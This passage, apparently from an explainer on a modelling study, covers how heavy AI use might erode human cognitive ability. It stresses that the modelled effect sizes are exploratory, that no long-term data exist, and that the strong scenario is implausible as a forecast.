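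The researchers chose the strength of AI's effects to explore what could happen, rather than estimating it from data on AI use. They know of no data that track people's abilities over several years of heavy use. The strong case is hard to believe as a forecast, since it implies an eventual loss of more than 20 IQ points with no added machine capability. The model can suggest what to look for in long-term data, but it can't establish whether a tipping point exists.
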